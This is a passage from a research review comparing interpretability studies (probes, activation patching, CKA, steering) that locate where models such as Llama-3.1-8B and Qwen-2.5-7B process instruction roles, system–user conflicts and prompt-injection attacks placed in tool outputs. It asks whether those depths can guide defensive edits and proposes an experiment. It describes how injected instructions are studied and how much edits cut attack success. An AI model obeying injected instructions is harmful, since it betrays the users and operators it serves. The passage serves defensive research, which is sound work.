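| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | system–user conflict | last prompt token | three outcome probes peak | 14, 20, 26 | 0.44, 0.63, 0.81 |
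| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32) | command in tool output | last prompt token | edit reduces attacks | 22 | 0.69 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | instruction or data | last prompt token | role probe reaches 100% | 4 | 0.14 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | request for a tool | last prompt token | role-component patch starts to work | 16–18 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | system–user conflict | last answer token | outcome probe peaks | 19 | 0.68 |
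| Usama and Chang | Qwen-2.5-7B (28) | 20 system prompts | user's message | steepest fall in CKA | last 6% | above 0.94 |
| Usama and Chang | Mistral-7B (32) | 20 system prompts | user's message | steepest fall in CKA | first 6% | below 0.06 |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b (24) | system–user conflict | first answer token | outcome probe peaks | 15 | 0.63 |

This comparison leaves out two well-known results. Pola and Balasubramanian plot the onset for each task but don't list the layers. Ye and colleagues report role scores from the middle layer by default because earlier work found that middle layers tend to carry the most meaning, so their use of that layer is not a finding about depth.

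Layer numbers are ambiguous by one or two. The vector that leaves layer 10 also enters layer 11, as the notation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* shows. Yu and colleagues count from 0 and read each layer's output, so their layer 16 reading comes after 17 layers of computation, and its relative depth could equally be 0.53. Neither *Who is In Charge?* nor Balp-Straffon and colleagues state where their count begins. Pola and Balasubramanian take the last layer before the drop as the onset, although choosing the first layer after it would give a number one higher.

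The measured depth also depends on which part of the layer the probe reads. In *Who is In Charge?*, the probe's curve levels off at layer 10 for attention output, layer 11 for the residual stream and layer 12 for feed-forward output. These choices could easily explain the gap between layers 10 and 12, but not the one between layers 10 and 26.

### Real and apparent disagreements

Layers 10 and 26 are compatible because layer 10 is where a curve stops rising steeply and layer 26 is where a curve is highest. For example, a score could climb steeply to 0.90 by layer 10, then rise slowly to its peak of 0.92 at layer 26. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose to steer at layer 12, so it doesn't mark the earliest depth at which steering works.

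The two studies may really disagree about where the peak is. Both fitted logistic regression probes at the last prompt token of the same model. *Who is In Charge?* describes layer 12 as the peak in one passage and as the levelling-off point in another, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the peak at layer 20. But the prompts and the scoring differ, and small differences determine where the peak falls on a nearly flat curve.

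The clearest difference between models is in tool choice, which Yu and colleagues tested with whole-vector patches in every model. The patches became effective between layers 14 and 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between layers 16 and 18 of 28 in both Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The gap is only two layers but about an eighth of the network's depth, so comparing models by relative depth can exaggerate a difference as well as remove one.

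Usama and Chang describe Pola and Balasubramanian's onset as complementing CKA, their own measure of where system prompts enter the computation. However, the onset concerns the instruction's tokens, while CKA compares the tokens of the user's message. Neither team reports the other's measure, but both studied Llama-3.2-3B, so it would be easy to check whether the two depths move together.

### From a depth to a defence

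The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang and colleagues organises more than 200 papers around the steps in its title: finding the components responsible for a behaviour, manipulating them, and so improving the model. Usama and Chang reason similarly, concluding that robust safety probably requires interventions at the layers that system prompts do not reach. Pola and Balasubramanian suggest that the onset could guide model design.

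Applied to prompt injection, the argument needs four premises:

1. Experiments locate the processing of roles or instructions at some depth.
2. That depth is the same in other models and with other prompts.
3. What the experiments found at that depth causes the model's behaviour.
4. The layers that normally cause a behaviour are the best ones to edit.

If all four held, a defence should act at that depth. The last is easy to overlook because it seems obvious that one should repair a fault where it occurs.

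### Whether experiments find a location

A probe gives a score for every layer, and the layer with the highest score need not be special. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to tell urgent medical cases from routine ones, using 400 short cases that physicians had labelled. The AUROC was between 0.954 and 0.982 in all 28 layers. Layer 23 had the highest score, but the scores are so close that this is weak evidence that the model recognises emergencies at that layer in particular.

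A probe may also be accurate before the process it is meant to locate could have begun. In Qwen-2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes for the outcome of a conflict at several tokens, including the last token of the system prompt. They report that accuracy stayed high when a probe was tested at the token where it was trained. But at the end of the system prompt, the model hasn't yet processed the user's instruction, so there is no conflict to resolve. The probe was presumably detecting the system's instruction, which in this benchmark also determines what the user will ask for. Probes trained at that token and tested at others, or trained at others and tested there, scored 0.47 to 0.53, which is chance.

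A probe can pass a shuffled-label test by reading a real property of the prompt that no later layer uses, so passing the test doesn't show that an instruction has taken hold at that depth.

Patching does better, because a successful patch identifies a layer and token that can affect the answer. A failed patch is harder to interpret. If the network holds the same information at several tokens, replacing one of them may change nothing, even though the network uses it. The title of the 2026 study of factual retrieval describes that process as redundant and distributed. Instructions may be handled similarly, since agents return to injected text well after the middle of the network.

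### Whether the depth carries over

Yu and colleagues ran one simple role probe on six models and recorded the first layer where it classified every example correctly.

| Model | Layers | First perfect layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 24 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 4 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 | 0.13 |
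| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 8 | 0.17 |

These depths are all in the first third of the network, which gives some support to a general pattern. The exact layers are uncertain. In the two Qwen models with published layer-by-layer figures, the early measurements are four layers apart, so an effect first seen at layer 4 could have started anywhere from layer 1 to layer 4. The pattern also depends on the prompts. When the probe had to separate trusted from untrusted memory in Qwen-2.5-7B, its accuracy didn't peak until layer 24.

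A rule that finds the right layer in some models can fail in another. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) looked for the point where a model stops collecting possible answers and starts choosing among them. It decoded each layer's vectors into likely next words and took the first layer where the top-ranked words were all allowed answers, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice test. This worked in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B. In Llama3-8B, the rule gave a layer long after the change had happened, because the top-ranked words still included some that weren't allowed answers. On a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", the word "neutral" ranked near the top in the middle layers, and on the multiple-choice test one of the letters was sometimes in lower case.

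Chat templates also make it harder to compare studies of different models. The Gemma-3 template merges the system prompt into the user's message, so "the last token of the system prompt" doesn't mean the same thing as in Llama. Format may matter less within one model. Yu and colleagues presented attacks to Qwen-2.5-7B in three formats and made the same edit at layer 20. Attack success fell from 84.4% to 31.3%, 32.3% and 34.4%. The best layers for an edit also stayed the same when they changed how randomly the model chose its words.

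The choice of models also limits the evidence. Much of the causal work uses open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because researchers need access to the vectors and patching takes many runs. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose Llama-3.1-8B for steering because it followed the system prompt less often than any other model they tested. That makes it a demanding test of steering, but it could process conflicts differently from Gemma-4-31B, which gave the system message real authority. Commercial models that mostly obey the system prompt could differ from both.

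Few results have been replicated. The steering result for conflicts comes from one model and four conflicts, and the patches that isolate the role component were tested only on Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, Yu and colleagues could read the role well (a peak AUROC of 0.975), and an edit lowered attack success from 82.5% to 34.0%, but they didn't sweep the layers, so we can infer little about depth from this work.

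### Whether the located signal causes the behaviour

A patch can change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how with a tiny network that turns an input x into three internal numbers, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals x. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0.

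When the input is 1, the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component from input 5 along a direction that weights the first two numbers equally changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, just as if the input had been 5. The network never uses either of the first two numbers to carry x to the output, but the patch makes the direction look like the place where the network keeps x. This happens because the first number differs between the inputs and the second affects the output.

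The paper found the same thing in a real language model, which had to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. A search for a direction that changed the answer when patched found one in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to the task. The paper also found a valid direction in the residual stream and confirmed it with separate experiments on the components that write and read it.

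Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many dimensions. One of their objections is to the test for a bad direction, which discards the part of the direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether patching the rest still works. In the tiny network, the third number alone should pass because it carries x, but patching the remaining part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so it fails the test.

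That objection is weaker than it looks because the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. According to the reply, the original implementation rescales this part to length 1, which would make matters worse. In the example, however, rescaling returns the output to 5. It does the same for the misleading direction, so the example can't show whether the test is any good.

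Their more serious objection is that the suspect directions switched the model's answer to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model normally gets 91.6% right. The original paper had measured how far the scores moved instead of how often the answer switched. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search hadn't found any relevant structure, misleading or not.

Both sides of the dispute agree that a direction should be checked with more than one kind of evidence, and for instructions this precaution matters more than the dispute itself. Yu and colleagues worked in the residual stream, where the problem is less likely according to the 2023 paper, and they used a difference of averages rather than searching for a direction that changed the output. Their late tool-choice flips are therefore more likely to come from the role direction overlapping with the choice of tool in late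 layers than from a dormant route. Either way, the patches don't show that differences in role normally drive that choice.

### Whether the cause is the best place to edit

Research on facts gave an early reason to doubt this premise. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, finds layers where restoring a vector brings back a fact that researchers have disrupted. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether those layers are also the best ones in which to rewrite the fact. For several editing methods, it predicted an edit's success from the choice of layer alone, then from both the layer and the tracing result for that fact. Adding the tracing result explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in success.

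Editing five layers at once didn't make tracing more useful. The relationship was strongest in a variant of the task where the edit had to work on a corrupted prompt, but even there tracing added only about 3%.

The tiny network suggests a reason. The same 2023 paper shows that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a common kind of small weight edit. An edit can therefore create a working route in a layer whether or not the model stored the fact there. This evidence is old and concerns facts, which the model has to recall from its weights, while an instruction is in the prompt. But the explanation is not specific to facts.

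*Interpretability without actionability* is a more recent test of Qwen-2.5-7B, which also appears in the instruction studies, and Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers tried to correct urgent cases that the models had missed, and counted how many correct detections they lost in the process.

| Method | Layer | Missed cases corrected | Correct detections lost |
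|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | concept layer | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | concept layer | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction where word rankings differed most | 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at the best probe layer | 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method needed ten times the standard strength. At standard strength it corrected five cases and lost five.

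The study supports a gap between reading and correcting, but probably exaggerates its size. It contrasts a probe's AUROC of 98.2% with a detection rate of 45.1%, which aren't comparable because AUROC covers every possible threshold while the detection rate reflects only one. The program that scored the answers also failed to recognize advice phrased in the third person. A better version of the program put Qwen's detection rate at 72.9%, which suggests that about 40 of the 79 "missed" cases were actually detected.

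The edits didn't match the probes either. The probes read an average over all the input tokens, whereas the steering in layers 22 and 23 changed only the last token. The sparse autoencoder edit produced no change at all, possibly because later layers compensated for it, as the paper suggests, or because it never took effect. Testing an edit known to change the answers would have settled this. On the other hand, the layer-23 direction was derived from the same cases it was used to correct, so the figure of 19 may be too high.

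In the instruction studies, too, the direction that was easiest to read information from was often a poor one to edit. Editing along Balp-Straffon and colleagues' most accurate probe direction hardly changed which instruction the model followed. Yu and colleagues also cite 2026 research on sparse autoencoders in which the most interpretable features were only slightly more useful for steering.

This undermines Usama and Chang's advice to intervene in the layers that safety prompts fail to reach. High CKA in a layer doesn't show that editing it would make the model safer, and they didn't test any such edits.

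### Inferences that survive

Comparisons are most reliable when only one thing changes. Yu and colleagues patched the same prompts at the same token of the same model, changing only the layer. Their results justify inferring that, for a simple tool choice, the last token's vector becomes decisive between layers 16 and 18 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their sweep of Llama-3.1-8B supports a similar inference, since the average shift in the scores rose from 2.3 at layer 14 to 14.3 at layer 16.

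A successful edit supports only the claim that this change, at this layer and token, affects this behaviour in this model. That can be enough for a defence, which doesn't have to copy how the network normally works. The defence still needs to be tested on new attacks. Depth results from the same model and a similar task can suggest which layers to try first.

It isn't safe to infer a layer's result on one measure from its result on another. A layer where a probe does well isn't necessarily a good layer to edit, and a failed edit doesn't show that the layer lacks the information.

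### One experiment with several measures

A single experiment could show how much of the spread comes from the measures. It would use at least four models: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, because most existing results are about them, and gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, because the system message increases compliance in both.

The prompts could come from Balp-Straffon and colleagues' 41 pairs of opposing instructions, which a program can check. Each pair would appear in both arrangements, with and without a conflict, and with each instruction in the system message, the user's message or a tool output. Some prompts would differ only in their role tags, to separate the effect of an instruction's source from the effect of its words. Most patching experiments lack this contrast. Each system instruction now has one fixed opponent, so a probe could predict the user's instruction from the system's. To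 prevent this, the researchers should also pair each system instruction with several different opponents.

The studies would take the same measurements at every layer for four tokens: the last token of the system prompt, the last token of the user's instruction, the last token of the whole prompt, and a token partway through the answer.

- Probes for the instruction, its role and the outcome, tested on kinds of conflict left out of training. The baseline would be a lookup table of conflict type and arrangement.
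- CKA with and without the system prompt, in the debiased version.
- Patches that swap the instruction, and patches between prompts that differ only in role tags, with both score shifts and flips.
- Steering at a strength tied to the natural difference between the two groups, along with a random direction and a direction already known to work.

The results would distinguish between several accounts. If a model settles conflicts at one depth, the outcome probe, the patches at the last prompt token and the steering should all change within a few layers of one another, including for new kinds of conflict. If a model represents the role but does not use it, the role probe should succeed, and swapping the tags' effects should change nothing at any layer or token, even though swapping the instruction has an effect. If the measures again disagree by 16 layers on identical prompts, the spread in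 Llama-3.1-8B comes from the methods.

The last step would test the argument for defences directly. The researchers would edit each layer in turn during new injection attacks and record how much less often the attacks succeeded. Then they would repeat the analysis from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* to check whether the probe, CKA and patching results for an attack predict how well an edit works better than the layer number alone does.

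The compute required looks manageable. With 400 prompt pairs, 32 layers and four tokens, one kind of patch takes 51,200 short runs in Llama-3.1-8B. Usama and Chang used about 79 GPU-hours for 35,700 runs on 17 models, some much larger. Yu and colleagues used about 80 GPU-hours.
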